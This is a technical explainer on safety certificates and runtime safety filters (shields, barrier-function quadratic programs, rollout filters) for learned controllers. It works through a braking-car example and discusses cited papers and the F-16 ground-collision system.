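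At whole-number speeds, the textbook formula falls short by v/20 metres. A shorter time step reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. If the step is T seconds and full braking brings the speed v to zero in a whole number of steps, the error is vT/2, which is 5 cm at 10 m/s and T = 0.01 s.

Unlike the car in the simplified simulation, a real car starts to slow down as soon as it brakes. But real controllers also act at intervals, which causes a separate problem. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, explain that satisfying a continuous-time barrier condition only when the controller takes a measurement does not ensure safety.

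Suppose the car moves in continuous time, with an exact stopping distance of v²/20, and the controller chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 s. With 5.5 m left at 10 m/s, F is −0.5. A barrier condition might let F rise at a rate of up to 20 times its distance below zero, which is 10 per second here. Coasting raises F at exactly that rate, so it is allowed. By the next measurement, the car is still moving at 10 m/s and needs 5 m to stop, but has only 4.5 m left.

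Breeden and colleagues derive tighter conditions that account for what can happen between measurements. One of them limits the function's rate of increase to 1/T times its distance below zero, minus a correction for how quickly that rate can itself increase. For the car, the correction is zero and the limit is 5 per second, so the controller must brake at 5 m/s² or more. If it brakes at exactly 5 m/s², the car slows to 9.5 m/s with 4.525 m left and needs 4.513 m to stop, a margin of about a centimetre.

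Such corrections can reduce the usable space by keeping the system away from a strip along the boundary of the safe set. Breeden and colleagues prove that the correction in this condition is at most half as large as in another of their conditions, which also improves on earlier work. In simulations of a unicycle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, their new conditions let the system complete its task in cases where the existing method failed.

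## How does a shield or safety filter stop an unsafe action?

A certificate identifies the states from which a controller can stay safe, but a learned policy may still choose an action that leads out of them. A safety filter has to stop such an action before the machine carries it out.

### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Suppose the braking car's task policy always coasts. At 6 m and 10 m/s, the filter's *monitor* predicts that coasting leads to the lost state at 5 m and rejects the action. An *intervention rule* then determines what the car does instead, such as braking fully or only as hard as necessary. Both parts rely on a *fallback policy*, here full braking, because the next state is acceptable only if the fallback can keep the car safe from there.

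Hsu and colleagues find these three parts in every safety filter and prove one theorem that covers all such filters. The theorem requires the monitor to accept an action only if the constraint holds now and the fallback could keep it satisfied from the next state onwards, under every allowed disturbance. It also requires that the intervention rule never let a rejected action through while the fallback's own action would pass. If the fallback's action passes at the start, the system stays safe whatever the task policy proposes, because each accepted action leaves the fallback available for later, though it may never have to run.

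Aerospace engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers don't need to reverify the filter each time they change the policy, and that verifying it gets no harder as the policy grows more complex. They also advise against a filter when a simple controller would do the job, because a filter adds components that can fail and need testing.

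### Solving a game in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the monitor from a finite model before training starts. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inflow valve to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

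The designer writes these rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for describing sequences of events. A standard translation turns them into a *safety automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads each observation and action and enters an error state as soon as a rule is broken. A rule such as "never hit the obstacle" needs only one state besides the error state. The valve rule needs more, because the automaton must track how long ago the valve last switched.

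The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a finite description of how the environment can respond, which must allow everything the real environment might do. In the tank's abstraction, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The controller has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the abstraction leaves this out because it doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

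The automaton and the abstraction together define a game between two players. At each turn, the environment chooses an observation that the abstraction allows and the controller chooses an action. The controller wins if the play never reaches an error state. The *winning region* is the set of game states from which it can always win, and the standard way to find it is to remove losing states in rounds:

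W₀ = all states except the error states

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ from which, whatever the environment does, some action leads back into Wₖ

The computation stops when a round removes nothing. This must happen eventually, because the game has finitely many states and the set never grows. The result is a *fixed point*, meaning that applying the rule again returns the same set.

The braking car becomes a finite game if it can only coast or brake fully, its speed is a whole number from 0 to 10 m/s, and its distance is a multiple of 0.1 m. Each round then checks one more step ahead.

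| Round | Distance required at 5 m/s | Distance required at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 | 0.9 m | 1.9 m |
| 5 | 1.5 m | 4.0 m |
| 7 | 1.5 m | 4.9 m |
| 8 | 1.5 m | 5.2 m |
| 10 | 1.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 11 | 1.5 m | 5.5 m |

The computation removes the state at 5 m and 10 m/s in the eighth round, which matches the collision on the eighth step in the braking table. For distances up to 10 m, the game has 1,111 states that satisfy the constraint, and the computation removes 220 of them. The remaining states are the car's maximal safe set on this grid.

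The tank's game has 602 states, most of them winning. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, so opening the valve at a higher level would risk an overflow before the valve could close. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres.

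Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given its abstraction of the environment. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, a later violation would be possible whatever the controller did next. A cruder abstraction allows more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

An abstraction that leaves out something the environment can do is worse, because the shield can then stop blocking unsafe actions. The controller only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, so the controller wins any play of the game in which the environment departs from the abstraction. In the tank example, all such plays lead to a single "paradise state" from which the controller always wins. The shield then permits every action, so one surge of inflow above the assumed 2 litres per second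 would switch off the protection.

A conservative abstraction is hard to build for a machine that moves continuously. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) approximates the transitions between states from a limited number of sample points, and describes the strategy it obtains with few points as "statistically safe". Tests can give evidence that such a shield is safe, but they can't rule out a dangerous transition that the samples missed.

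### Before or after the agent

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield in one of two positions. A *preemptive shield* sits before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed shield* sits after the agent, passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. The post-posed shield also works with an already trained policy that was never designed to accept a list.

Preemptive and post-posed shields use the same winning region. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-posed shield from a preemptive one. The post-posed shield selects the agent's own action if it is on the preemptive shield's list of allowed actions, and otherwise selects another action from the list.

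Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

| Task | Rules | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes; no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s |
| Submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest* | Surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface without divers while oxygen is sufficient | Not reported |
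| Water tank | No overflow or dry tank; keep each valve setting for three steps | Less than 1 s |

In the driving task, the shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Shielded agents also tended to learn faster in the grid worlds, and the shielded tank controllers reached an optimal policy sooner. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing performance.

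The driving shield was quick to compute because its only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. In each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees. This gave it a turning radius of about 23 pixels, so it had room to turn away from a wall. The experiments show that a shield may need to know little about a task, but they were favourable cases. The grid-world abstractions were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only images.

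### Switching at the boundary

A machine with continuous states and actions doesn't need a finite game if its designer has a reachability function. Let F be the function for the safest possible policy, so that F(x) ≤ 0 marks the maximal safe set. The filter computes the next state under the proposed action and applies

- the proposed action, if F(next state) ≤ 0;
- otherwise, the action that gives the lowest F(next state).

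When disturbances are possible, the filter uses the highest value of F that any allowed disturbance could produce. The filter is least-restrictive because it overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of the maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues say that the computation required for F limits the general method to systems with at most about six continuous state variables.

A least restrictive filter can still intervene harshly. Suppose the car starts 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s with a policy that always coasts. The table compares the switch with a filter that applies the minimum braking needed to keep the car in the maximal safe set.

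| Filter | Braking at each step (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Switch to full braking | 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Smallest sufficient braking | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 |

Both filters stop the car exactly at the obstacle. The switch releases the brakes for one step in the middle, because after five steps of full braking the car has just enough room to coast for one more. This alternation between braking and coasting is called *chatter*, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant.

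One remedy is a *latched* filter, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds, such as the car coming to a complete stop. An *unlatched* filter returns control to the task policy as soon as its proposed action passes the check.

### The barrier-function quadratic program

The filter with the smallest sufficient braking avoids chatter but still brakes at the last moment. A barrier function spreads the intervention over a longer time. For many machines, the action u enters the dynamics linearly, so the state changes at the rate

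ẋ = f₀(x) + G(x)u,

where f₀ describes how the state would change if u were zero and G describes the effect of the action. At each moment, the filter solves

minimize ½‖u − u_task‖² over the available actions u

subject to ∇B(x) · (f₀(x) + G(x)u) ≤ −α(B(x)).

The first line minimizes the distance between the action u and the policy's proposal u_task. In the second, ∇B is the gradient of the barrier function B, so the left side is the rate at which B changes. The second line is therefore the continuous-time form of the earlier barrier condition. Because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear, this is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly.

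In continuous time, the car's barrier function is B = −d + v²/20, and its rate of change is v + va/10. If α(z) = z, with time in seconds, the constraint at 10 m/s becomes

a ≤ d − 15.

A coasting car can therefore keep coasting at 15 m. If it were still moving at 10 m/s, the required braking would be 5 m/s² at 10 m and the full 10 m/s² at 5 m. Inside the safe set, full braking always satisfies the constraint, so the program has a solution.

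The program has no explicit fallback, but Hsu and colleagues identify an implicit one, the action that makes B fall fastest. They also note that a sufficiently smooth reachability function can serve as the barrier function, which combines the maximal safe set with gradual intervention.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated a car driving at a wall with both kinds of filter, updating the controller ten times per second. The barrier filters were slightly more conservative than the switches because of the α term, which makes their response gradual. The designer can choose a steeper α so that the filter intervenes later, but it then intervenes more abruptly.

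### Filters that simulate the fallback

Reachability and barrier filters need a suitable function before the machine runs. *Model predictive shielding* instead tests each proposed action by simulation. It requires a model, a fallback policy and a small set of states that are known to be safe, such as those of a parked car. At every step, the filter

1. simulates the proposed action for one step;
2. simulates the fallback policy from the resulting state;
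3. accepts the action if the simulation satisfies the constraint throughout and ends in the known safe set.

Otherwise, it applies the fallback policy.

When the car is 7 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, coasting for one step would bring it to 6 m. In simulation, full braking from there stops the car with 0.5 m to spare, so the filter lets it coast. On the next step, coasting would bring the car to 5 m, and the simulated car hits the obstacle even under full braking. The filter therefore rejects coasting and brakes from 6 m, which stopped the car in time in the previous step's simulation.

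The simulation must be long enough for the fallback to reach the known safe set. If the fallback gets only five steps, the car can stop from at most 5 m/s. The filter would then brake a car moving at 10 m/s down to 5 m/s, even with a kilometre of free road ahead. This is inconvenient but not dangerous, because the filter, unlike the short-horizon planner discussed earlier, requires a safe final state.

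Some machines cannot reach safety by stopping. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that fixed-wing aircraft fly loiter circles and spacecraft follow natural orbits instead. Designers can shorten the simulation needed at runtime by computing a larger safe set in advance.

The fallback may be a neural network that sometimes fails. If the filter stores the most recent trajectory that passed the check, it can follow that trajectory to the known safe set whenever the network produces no new one that passes. As long as the dynamics model is accurate, the network's quality affects how often the filter intervenes, but not whether the system is safe.

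With disturbances, the filter must track the set of all states they could produce instead of a single simulated trajectory. The entire set must avoid violations and end in the known safe set. For the car with worn brakes, the filter must therefore reject any action that leaves less than the 6.76 m calculated earlier for 10 m/s.

A *predictive safety filter* replaces the fixed fallback with a plan that it computes anew at every step:

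minimize ‖u₀ − u_task‖² over the planned actions u₀, …, u_N₋₁

subject to h(xₖ) ≤ 0 for every predicted state before the last,

and x_N in the known safe set.

Only the first action appears in the objective. The later actions show that a safe continuation exists, and the filter can choose them freely. For the car at 6 m, the solution is to brake at 5 m/s² and then brake fully. On a wider road, such a filter might find a swerve that a braking-only fallback would miss. Hsu and colleagues describe a version for disturbed systems that tightens the constraints to leave room for deviations from the plan. If the optimization has no solution at some step, the filter uses the rest of its last feasible plan. Hsu and colleagues caution that the optimization can be demanding for systems with many variables or complicated constraints.

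### Masking, replacing and projecting

The designs differ in how much choice they leave to the policy. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so the policy can take whichever remaining action it ranks highest. This works well when there are few actions and the policy can choose from a list that changes at every step.

*Replacing* substitutes an action after the policy has chosen and works with any policy, even a human pilot. However, the replacement can be poor. The post-posed shield by Alshiekh and colleagues may substitute any fixed safe action, regardless of the task. If a robot's policy chooses an unsafe left turn to avoid a queue, the shield might make the robot reverse even though turning right is also safe.

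*Projecting* selects the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposed, as the quadratic program does. It suits continuous actions, for which "nearest" has a definite meaning. But the nearest safe action may not be the most useful. If an action combines steering and braking, which safe action is nearest depends on how the designer weighs a degree of steering against a unit of braking.

Alshiekh and colleagues improve replacement by having the agent rank several actions and the shield apply the highest-ranked safe one. In the larger grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the optimal path. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* observes that a shield may have several valid actions to choose from when it intervenes, and treats this choice as a separate optimization problem.

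Other methods try to avoid having to replace actions. Hsu and colleagues describe a driving planner that accounts for its safety filter and swerves gently when another car nudges towards it, before the filter has to act. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* finds that adding a shield only after training can hurt performance more than training with it, because the learned strategy may conflict with the shield.

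### The ground-collision system on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

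The system works much like model predictive shielding with a human as the task policy. It predicts the path a recovery would take and takes over if that path meets the terrain on a digital map, plus a safety buffer. The fallback is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. Engineers can verify this one fixed manoeuvre in advance, and it matches what pilots learn in training. Once the system takes over, it keeps control until the aircraft will clear the terrain.

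The system's requirements ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The last exclusion guards against errors in the measured state, because with a faulty navigation system, its avoidance manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

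Its designers also had to decide how late it should act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. Based on this, an automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds left doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

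One rescue shows that a runtime filter can work in service, but not how often it fails. Hobbs and colleagues mention that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable. They also cite a pilot who expected that a single false activation would lead pilots to turn the system off.

### How a filter can fail with a correct safe set

Violations between control steps, described earlier for barrier functions, can also occur with filters that simulate the future. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking a finite number of points along a trajectory does not prove that the system stays safe between them. If a filter predicts a drone's position every 0.1 s at 20 m/s, the predicted positions are 2 m apart, and a wall 1 m thick can fit between two of them. Smaller time steps reduce the risk, and a large enough margin around the constraint can eliminate it.

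A delay can make a filter act too late. When the car is 6 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, it can still avoid a collision by braking immediately. If the command reaches the brakes one step late, the car is 5 m away, where full braking fails. A filter can compensate by predicting the state in which its action will take effect, or by adding a buffer. At 10 m/s, the buffer must grow by a metre for each 0.1 s of delay. Large buffers cause unnecessary interventions, which is why F-16 pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying, though it gives less protection.

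A filter can also keep a machine safe while preventing it from finishing its task. For example, a robot that can move in any direction on a flat floor may have to reach a point directly behind a long wall, with a policy that always directs it straight toward that point. Near the wall, the quadratic program removes the part of this motion that leads into the wall and keeps the part along it. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal, where it stops permanently because the motion no longer has any part along the wall.

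The robot has reached an *unwanted equilibrium*, a state in which the filtered action is zero although the task is incomplete. Moving sideways would be safe, but if the policy proposes moving forward at 1 m/s, standing still differs from that proposal by 1 m/s and moving sideways at 1 m/s differs by about 1.4 m/s, so the filter keeps the robot still. A predictive filter has the same weakness if it minimizes only the change to the first action. The task policy or a separate planner must supply the detour. A shield's winning region guarantees that a safe action is always available, but it does not guarantee progress either.

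Two filters can each be correct and still allow no action in common. Suppose a truck follows the braking car at a constant 10 m/s. The car can't accelerate, so if it drops below 10 m/s, the truck will eventually hit it. The maximal safe set for the truck constraint therefore contains only states in which the car moves at 10 m/s or more, and at exactly 10 m/s the only safe action is to coast. But at 6 m from the obstacle, the car must brake at 5 m/s² or more, so no action satisfies both constraints.

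Hobbs and colleagues give a formal condition meant to ensure that a quadratic program with several barriers always has a solution. The formula tests each barrier separately, and each one passes here, so the condition does not exclude this case. They recommend a backup controller for when the solver finds no solution, but no backup could satisfy both constraints here.

A designer can find the conflict before the car is on the road by computing one safe set for all the constraints together. Alshiekh and colleagues do this by building a single game from the crash rule and the bomb rule. For the car and the truck, a conflict would show up as an empty joint winning region.

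Computing filters jointly takes a lot of computation for large systems, so some aircraft use separate filters. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that responds to the most critical danger first. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also to leave its permitted airspace, the system may avoid the ground but leave the airspace. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes more time and money to develop.

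## Are a certificate and a shield two forms of the same object?

A certificate assigns a number to every state, whereas a filter changes actions. If the constraint concerns only the current state, as h(x) ≤ 0 does, an engineer can construct either one from the other, because both describe a control-invariant set. But a certificate doesn't determine which safe action the filter should choose, and a filter doesn't determine how close a state is to danger.

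### From a certificate to a filter

Given a certificate F, the filter allows the actions in

A(x) = {u : F(f(x, u)) ≤ 0}.

The filter passes a proposed action if it is in A(x) and otherwise replaces it with one that is. Wherever F(x) ≤ 0, the certificate guarantees that A(x) contains at least one action and that every action in A(x) leads to another state with F ≤ 0. If the system starts in such a state, the filter therefore always has a safe action available, whatever the task policy proposes.

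The braking car's certificate is F(x) = −d + S(v), where S(v) is the stopping distance. At d = 6 m and v = 10 m/s, A(x) contains every acceleration from −10 to −5 m/s².

A larger certified set lets the filter intervene less, and the maximal safe set gives the most freedom. Hsu and colleagues state this limiting case as a proposition about a "perfect" filter. It assumes that the dynamics are known up to a disturbance within known bounds. Let A*(x) contain the actions that keep the next state in the maximal safe set under every allowed disturbance. Then a filter exists that

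- returns an action from A*(x) whenever A*(x) is not empty;
- leaves the proposed action unchanged whenever it belongs to A*(x);
- satisfies the constraint forever from any start in the maximal safe set.

Hsu and colleagues add that the filter does not reduce achievable performance. A policy that is safe on its own never proposes an action outside A*(x), so the filter never changes it, and the best safe policy remains available. The proposition establishes only that such a filter exists, not that anyone can compute it.

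*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the same filter for random dynamics. The filter requires every possible next state, however unlikely, to lie in the maximal safe set, so it also rules out violations completely.

### From a filter to a certificate

Now suppose an engineer has a working filter but no certificate. The filter is *memoryless*, meaning its output depends only on the current state and the proposed action. Let D be the set of states from which the filtered system satisfies the constraint forever, whatever the task policy proposes.

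From any state in D, whatever the proposal, the filter applies some action and the system moves to a next state. If some sequence of proposals could cause a violation from that next state, the original proposal followed by that sequence could cause one from the starting state. This would contradict the definition of D, so the next state is also in D. D is therefore control-invariant, and it lies within the constrained set. The indicator function of D, which is 0 inside D and 1 outside, is a certificate.

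Some filters have memory. A latched filter, for example, must store whether the fallback is in control. The argument still works if we replace D with the set of all states that the filtered system can visit from its safe starting states. From each state in this set, the filter moves the system to a state that is also in the set, so the set is control-invariant too.

The indicator function proves safety but has little other use. It has the same value 1 cm inside the boundary as 100 m inside, and its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so a quadratic program can't use it to slow the car gradually.

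Converting a filter into a certificate and back can also change its behaviour. A filter that ignores every proposal and always brakes fully is correct everywhere in the car's maximal safe set, so its certificate is the indicator function of that set. Unlike the original, the filter built from that function is least-restrictive and lets the car coast whenever coasting is safe, even though both filters have the same certificate.

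### A gap in the Universal Safety Filter Theorem

The theorem by Hsu and colleagues that covers all safety filters combines both directions. In symbols, let π_b be the fallback policy, M(x, u) the monitor, which accepts an action when M ≤ 0, and φ(x, u) the action that the filter applies when the task policy proposes u. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. If M(x, u) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0, and from every possible next state the fallback policy satisfies the constraint forever.
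2. If M(x, π_b(x)) ≤ 0, then M(x, φ(x, u)) ≤ 0 for every proposal u.

If M(x₀, π_b(x₀)) ≤ 0 at the initial state x₀, the theorem concludes that the filtered system satisfies the constraint at every step.

As stated, these assumptions are slightly too weak. A monitor for the braking car could work correctly at exactly 10 m/s but reject every action at any other speed. When the monitor rejects the fallback's action too, the filter passes whatever the task policy proposes. Both assumptions hold. At 6 m and 10 m/s, the filter makes the car brake at 5 m/s², which brings it to 5 m and 9.5 m/s. Full braking would still stop it in time, but the monitor now rejects every action, including full braking. The second assumption then requires nothing, and the car may coast into the obstacle.

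The proof also requires every accepted action to lead to a state in which the monitor accepts the fallback's action. All the filters that Hsu and colleagues derive from the theorem meet this condition, so the gap doesn't affect them.

With the extra condition, the theorem also yields a certificate, namely

F(x) = M(x, π_b(x)).

The first assumption implies that h(x) ≤ 0 wherever F(x) ≤ 0. The extra condition, which is missing from the theorem, implies that the fallback's action leads from any such state to another state with F ≤ 0. This condition distinguishes a certificate from an arbitrary function that is positive wherever the constraint fails.

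### The winning region is a maximal safe set

The algorithm that computes a shield's winning region removes states in rounds. When it stops, every remaining state has an action that leads back into the region, so the region is control-invariant. The region also contains every other control-invariant set within the constraint, because each state in such a set always has an action that leads back into the set, so no round can remove it. The winning region is therefore the maximal safe set of the finite model.

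The shield is the filter A(x) for that set. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes it as a *maximally permissive winning strategy*. A strategy is a rule that assigns a set of permitted actions to each history of play, and a maximally permissive one allows every play that any winning strategy allows. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites the classical result that a safety game has at most one such strategy, which is memoryless and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

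The safe set that a game describes depends on which player moves first. In the games of Cano and colleagues, the controller acts and the environment then picks the next state. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), the player responsible for safety sees the opponent's move before choosing. Suppose a rock may fall to a robot's left or right, and the robot must step to one side. The robot can be sure of avoiding the rock only if it sees where the rock is falling before it steps. Robust control invariance is usually defined with the controller choosing before the disturbance, so a game in which the environment moves first fits that definition only if its state includes the move that the controller has already seen.

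The finite model's maximal safe set may be smaller than the real machine's. Suppose a shield for the braking car rounds the distance down to a whole metre, while speeds are still whole numbers and the car either coasts or brakes fully. In any step in which the car moves, it may cross into the next cell, so the shield must assume that it loses a metre. Stopping from 10 m/s takes ten steps, and the shield demands 10 m instead of 5.5 m. Its winning region corresponds to the certificate

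F(x) = v − ⌊d⌋,

where ⌊d⌋ is the distance rounded down. This certificate is valid for the real car at whole-number speeds. Full braking reduces v by 1, and since the car travels at most 1 m per step, it reduces ⌊d⌋ by at most 1.

A careless abstraction can cause the opposite problem. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) notes that a shield computed from true-or-false statements about a physical system may rely on a winning strategy that the system cannot carry out. For example, the strategy might require "speed below 5" and "speed above 7" at once if the model treats them as unrelated. The method therefore checks during synthesis which combinations are possible.

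*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) reports that developers usually don't compute the most permissive shield, either because the abstraction leaves out some valid reactions or because the computation of the winning region doesn't terminate. The resulting shield can still be correct, but it may block safe actions.

### Rollout filters compute the certificate on demand

Model predictive shielding seems to have no certificate at all, since it only simulates the fallback from the next state. But the simulation evaluates one. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, write down the function behind such methods. In discrete time, and with the sign convention used for h, it is

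F_T(x) = max{h(x₀), h(x₁), …, h(x_T), h₀(x_T)}.

Starting from x₀ = x, the fallback visits the states x₁, …, x_T in T steps, and h₀ is zero or negative in the known safe set. If the fallback keeps the system in that set once it arrives, the zero-sublevel set of F_T is control-invariant and never shrinks as T increases. When T is long enough for the fallback to finish its manoeuvre from every state where it can keep the system safe, F_T certifies the same states as the fallback's reachability function.

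Model predictive shielding accepts an action if F_T(next state) ≤ 0. It needs only the sign of F_T at that state, so it never stores the function. A *backup control barrier function* uses F_T in a quadratic program instead of switching to the fallback.

Full braking is the best fallback, so a filter that uses it accepts the same actions at 6 m and 10 m/s as the least-restrictive filter. If the fallback braked at only 5 m/s², the filter would reject every action in this state, because even after one step of full braking the car would be at 5 m and 9 m/s, and the fallback would need 8.55 m to stop it.

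Kim and colleagues identify this as a general source of unnecessary interventions. The filter checks whether the fallback could save the system, even when the task policy would continue safely. Another rollout filter, *gatekeeper*, simulates running the task policy for different lengths of time before switching to the fallback, and chooses the latest switching time that passes the check. Kim and colleagues prove that *gatekeeper* leaves the task policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided its search includes the next control step.

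Suppose the task policy coasts until the car is 5.5 m from the obstacle and then brakes fully, while the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². At 10.5 m from the obstacle and 10 m/s, model predictive shielding rejects coasting, because the fallback would then need 10.5 m to stop and have only 9.5 m. With a horizon of at least 1.5 s, gatekeeper doesn't intervene, because the task policy stops the car at the obstacle by itself within that time. But gatekeeper's check depends on the task policy, so a state that passed before may fail after a training update, whereas a certificate built only from the fallback remains valid.

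### The same car under five filters

The table compares filters for the car at 10 m/s. "Weakest braking allowed" means the gentlest braking that passes the check at 6 m. The last column gives the shortest distance at which the car may coast for another step. The barrier filter uses F = −d + S(v) with α(z) = 0.1z.

| Filter | Weakest braking allowed at 6 m | Braking applied at 6 m if the policy coasts | Coasting allowed from |
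|---|---|---|---|
| Least-restrictive switch | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 6.5 m |
| Rollout, full-braking fallback | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 6.5 m |
| Barrier condition | 9.5 m/s² | 9.5 m/s² | 15.5 m |
| Shield, grid of 0.1 m and 1 m/s | 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 6.5 m |
| Shield, grid of 1 m and 1 m/s | None passes | No guarantee | 11 m |

The barrier figure follows from its limit on how fast F may rise. At 6 m, F is −0.5, so its next value can be at most −0.45. The next distance is 5 m, so the stopping distance from the next speed can be at most 4.55 m. That speed can therefore be at most 9.05 m/s, which requires braking of at least 9.5 m/s². In practice, this filter would have started to brake long before the distance fell to 6 m.

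The shield with the fine grid requires full braking for a different reason. It represents only whole-number speeds, so 9.5 m/s isn't available, and 10 m/s is too fast.

At whole-number speeds, the first four filters have the same safe set, but the braking they require in the same state ranges from 5 to 10 m/s². A proof that two filters have equivalent certificates therefore doesn't show that they will feel the same to a passenger or be equally easy for a policy to work with. Only the coarse shield has a smaller safe set. It excludes a car travelling at 10 m/s with between 5.5 m and 10 m of room, although full braking would stop the car in time.

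### When the current state is not enough

Some rules depend on the past. Suppose that, for comfort, the car may increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² per step. At a distance of 5.5 m and a speed of 10 m/s, it must brake fully at once. It can do so if it was already braking at 5 m/s² or more, but not if it was coasting. One car may therefore be able to stay safe while another at the same distance and speed cannot, and a certificate that depends only on distance and speed cannot distinguish them. Adding the previous acceleration to the state makes this possible.

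Cano and colleagues work this out for constraints on *discrete derivatives*. If sₜ is the position at step t and the time step is Δ, speed and acceleration are

(sₜ − sₜ₋₁)/Δ and (sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂)/Δ².

A constraint of order k, such as a limit on acceleration for k = 2, depends on the last k + 1 positions. The standard way to handle such a constraint is a *history game*, whose states are sequences of k + 1 positions. A sequence that violates the constraint is then a bad state, so the usual computation applies. The winning region of this game is still a maximal safe set, but of histories rather than positions.

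They prove that a shield needs to store only k positions, because the proposed action supplies the candidates for the next one, and that k positions are sometimes necessary. For an acceleration limit with 100 possible positions, storing two positions instead of three reduces the number of sequences from a million to 10,000. If a task limits speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), their algorithm handles the speed limit first and removes the sequences from which that limit can no longer be guaranteed before it considers the others. In their experiments, both improvements substantially reduced the computation needed for synthesis.

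### Keeping a task possible does not complete it

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) extends value-based filters to specifications that combine prohibitions with tasks, such as "fetch the key before opening the door". Each infinite trajectory is scored by how well it satisfies the specification. Under the sign convention used for h, a score of zero or less means success. The value of a history is the lowest score that any continuation of it can achieve. The filter passes an action if the resulting value is at most zero, and otherwise applies the action that leads to the lowest value.

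This value function works like a certificate over histories, and the filter keeps success possible at every step. That is enough to enforce a rule such as "never hit the obstacle", because any violation happens at a particular step and makes success impossible from then on. But if a task has no deadline, keeping success possible does not guarantee that the task is ever completed.

So and colleagues give a counterexample with two states, 0 and 1, where each action selects the next state and the task is to reach 1 eventually. The filter never intervenes on a policy that always selects 0, because the system could still select 1 at the next step, so the policy never reaches 1. The guarantee holds if every task has a deadline. If the system must reach 1 within 60 steps, the filter blocks 0 on the last permitted step. More generally, So and colleagues prove that the filter ensures success for any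 specification that is satisfied whenever it remains satisfiable forever.

The demonstration of the filter uses a grid world with two agents, who must reach a worksite within 60 steps, collect gear before entering, and keep exactly two units apart, among other rules. One agent's policy pursued only coffee or tea, but the filter still steered both agents to satisfy the specification. A filter that enforced only the wall and distance rules kept them safe but left them deadlocked. The theorem doesn't fully cover this demonstration, because the specification also requires the agents to keep returning to the wood and the saw, with no deadline. The filter alone can't guarantee these visits if a policy postpones them forever.

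### Filters without a certificate and certificates without an action

A filter with too short a look-ahead may have no certificate for the states in which engineers use it. *GenSys* (2021), a tool for solving games over infinite state spaces, relies on the fact that after k rounds of removal, the remaining states are exactly those that a controller can keep safe for at least k steps. This set need not be control-invariant before the computation reaches its fixed point. After five rounds, the set for the braking car still contains 5 m at 10 m/s, so a filter based on it would let a car at 6 m coast into a certain collision. The filter is correct for cars at 5 m/s or less, since they can stop within five steps. Converting the filter to a certificate is useful here because the engineer must then name the states in which the filter is correct.

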